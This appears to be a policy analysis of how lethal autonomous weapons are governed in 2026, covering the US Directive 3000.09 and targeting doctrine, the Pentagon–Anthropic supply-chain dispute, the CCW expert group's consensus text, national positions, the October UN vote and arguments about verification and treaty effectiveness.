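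Software can enforce a ceiling on civilian deaths, but the law doesn't set the number. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on US policy, describes Israeli thresholds in Gaza that permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas target. Proportionality requires comparing the civilian deaths a particular strike would cause with what that strike would achieve. A standing ceiling saves time because nobody has to make that comparison.

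### American policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute commentary gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input during the fight than an armed drone circling over a city.

The directive also requires senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the head of research and later by the head of acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

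Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and a legal review but not this senior review, so the classification matters. If an operator selects every target, a swarm may count as semi-autonomous even though its software finds the candidates, chooses which drone attacks and reassigns the task when a drone is lost. Those reassignments deserve a senior official's attention, but the directive doesn't clearly require it.

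The joint targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 points towards more autonomy. NDTV, carrying Bloomberg's report, quotes a new chapter on the future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to use such a system, and the doctrine still makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. But procurement officials could reasonably take the forecast as a hint to buy such systems.

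On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons, according to an AP report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public. The department may have finished one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so the 2023 text may not be the latest.

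The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and calls for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The approved mission is mostly to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. It doesn't mention human judgement, though nothing in it exempts the command from the directive.

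Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and its special buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee has drafted a rival version with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. That authority could be a problem because a command under pressure to field drones quickly would also be judging whether they were ready.

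The Pentagon has also fought over autonomous weapons with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and made a deal with its competitor OpenAI, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability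 to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

### What the expert group agreed

States decided in 2016 to set up the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met since then. From 2024, its task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That wording let states discuss rules without first agreeing whether they would be legally binding.

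The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but left open when people had to exercise that control. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegations whether control could be indirect, for instance exercised before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). He later moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). In March 2026 the United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

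By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Italy's delegate described the agreed control as direct or indirect, which suggests the answer to the chair's question was yes.

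Turkey joined the consensus but attached many conditions. It told the group that the references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. On its reading, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. A commander who sent the drone into the wood could agree with each of these points.

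The report also contains the first agreed description of these weapons. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This differs from Just Security's account of American practice, in which the classification can depend on how users choose to operate the weapon. The chair also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the attackers have identified and letting the weapon choose targets within a whole class. Only the second clearly counts as the weapon selecting its own targets. This distinction helps with the case of the scattered tank formation, but it doesn't settle whether a lone tank still belongs to the formation.

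Brazil complained that the final text dropped earlier drafts' references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that humans authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. For swarms, that requirement might have been the most useful sentence in the document, since it would have applied when drones widened their search or switched to a different kind of target.

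### What governments and the Red Cross want

The week after the experts finished, states met to prepare for the Review Conference. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their positions in their own words.

The United States called the report a collective success and asked for a multi-year mandate to work out in more detail how existing law applies to these weapons. It wanted the work to include subgroups of legal and technical experts and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In early October it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

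Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods", a rule that wouldn't require much. Its tone was friendlier than in 2023, when, as Hiebert recalls, a Russian diplomat said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

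China made only a brief statement, welcoming the report and hoping for a next mandate acceptable to everyone. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", an ambiguity she considers deliberate. Israel praised the CCW as the right forum and stressed that the result doesn't prejudge the nature of any instrument. In an earlier United Nations session, it had welcomed adding the words "with lethal force" to the description, which presumably excludes some systems.

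Brazil wants a new binding protocol and has spoken for 47 states in favour of negotiations. Algeria made a similar call for the African members. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate "will not solve any outstanding issues". Norway also wants binding rules but would combine them with practical guidelines, which could make it easier for reluctant governments to take part. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

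The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for a binding instrument in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). At the September meeting, the Red Cross delegate welcomed the report for affirming human control but called the lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity".

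### The October vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The resolution has political weight but doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

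The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the talks ran past 4 a.m. on the last night. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

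The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, Anews reported. The lack of a mandate to negotiate may matter less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests, because any member could have refused the final text even with one. But the group will now have to spend some of its two years debating what kind of instrument to write.

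### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient, according to bdnews24 (2026). They have a good case for the worst uses, since an officer who let a swarm strike anything shaped like a lorry in a market town would already be breaking the rules on distinction and precautions. The Lieber Institute commentary gives a second American argument, that no fixed threshold of human control could suit every weapon and mission. A badly written threshold might even do harm if commanders came to believe that a person pressing a button made an attack lawful.

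Existing law is harder to apply to intermediate cases. For example, it doesn't clearly establish whether someone has to judge an attack again when one drone takes over another's approved strike, as drone 12 did. Austria fears that each country will settle such questions for itself and that their interpretations will differ. The chair, In den Bosch, has also said that some states think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability.

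The American position is a little awkward, because if it will take several more years of expert work to agree on how the rules apply, they are not yet much help to a commander with a swarm. That work could still produce guidance instead of a treaty, and good guidance might be enough to settle what "precautions" means for a handover.

Guidance on existing law could not create the ban the Red Cross wants on autonomous weapons that target people, though. The law today allows armed forces to attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon, so the ban would be a new rule. Whether existing law suffices depends largely on whether one wants that ban. Clarifying the rule on proportionality would not satisfy a government that objects to machines choosing which people to kill, however accurately they do it.

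### The price of consensus

The 70 CCW members that want negotiations make up 55% of the membership, but a single state can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, accuses a small group of states of abusing this rule in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

The September text clearly lost some of its content in reaching consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes campaigners who blame the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken it. The most important loss is predictability, because Stop Killer Robots treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as a key part of meaningful human control, and people can't understand effects they can't predict.

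But the consensus rule is also why the United States, Russia and Israel have accepted a common description of these weapons and a statement that people must exercise control and judgement. A majority vote would have produced a stronger text that those three could ignore. "Blocked" therefore describes the talks on binding rules fairly well, but is too strong for the talks as a whole.

States that want a ban can also negotiate one outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after the CCW agreed only to restrict them, and the result was the 1997 treaty. South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned at the September meeting against moving the talks, as did India and South Korea. They may be right that parallel sets of rules would cause confusion. But if the next two years produce only another set of elements, the 163 votes in New York will make leaving Geneva look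 much more attractive.

### Checking software

Another objection is that nobody could verify compliance with a rule on human control. Satellites can help inspectors count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone waits for an operator's order. An army could program every drone it displayed to wait for that order, then remove the requirement with a software update the night before a battle. Inspectors would probably need the code, but Turkey has stated on record that the September text must not require anyone to share source code or training data.

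This is a strong argument against expecting arms-control inspections, but a weaker one against having a rule at all. Nobody can verify beforehand that an army will obey the ban on attacking civilians, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. When such rules work, they work through training, lawyers who can tell a commander "no", and investigations after something goes wrong.

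Some rules would also be easier to investigate than others. Engineers who captured a drone intact might be able to find out whether its classifier searched for people, which would partly show whether it broke a ban on weapons that target people. They could not tell from the wreckage whether an officer had thought carefully before launching it. They would need logs showing what the officer knew and when, but the September text no longer mentions traceability.

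### Binding only the willing

Singapore made the most practical case against hurrying into a treaty. It shares the hope for binding rules, but told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". The United States similarly argues that fixed standards would restrict armies that obey them but not their enemies.

Both sides can cite the mine ban. It led many countries to destroy their stocks, although Russia, China and the United States never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could feel the same pressure to withdraw, especially if they thought that waiting for a person's approval would lose them a war in which communications were jammed.

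How much a treaty would limit its members' forces depends on what it forbids. The Red Cross's proposal would restrict automatic missile defences but not ban them, so a member could still protect its ships and bases. Requiring a person to judge each attack on a vehicle would limit forces more, because drones that lost contact with their operators would have to give up some of their targets.

Voluntary rules might not bring in the major powers either. Hiebert reports that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a recent non-treaty agreement on responsible military AI. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined.
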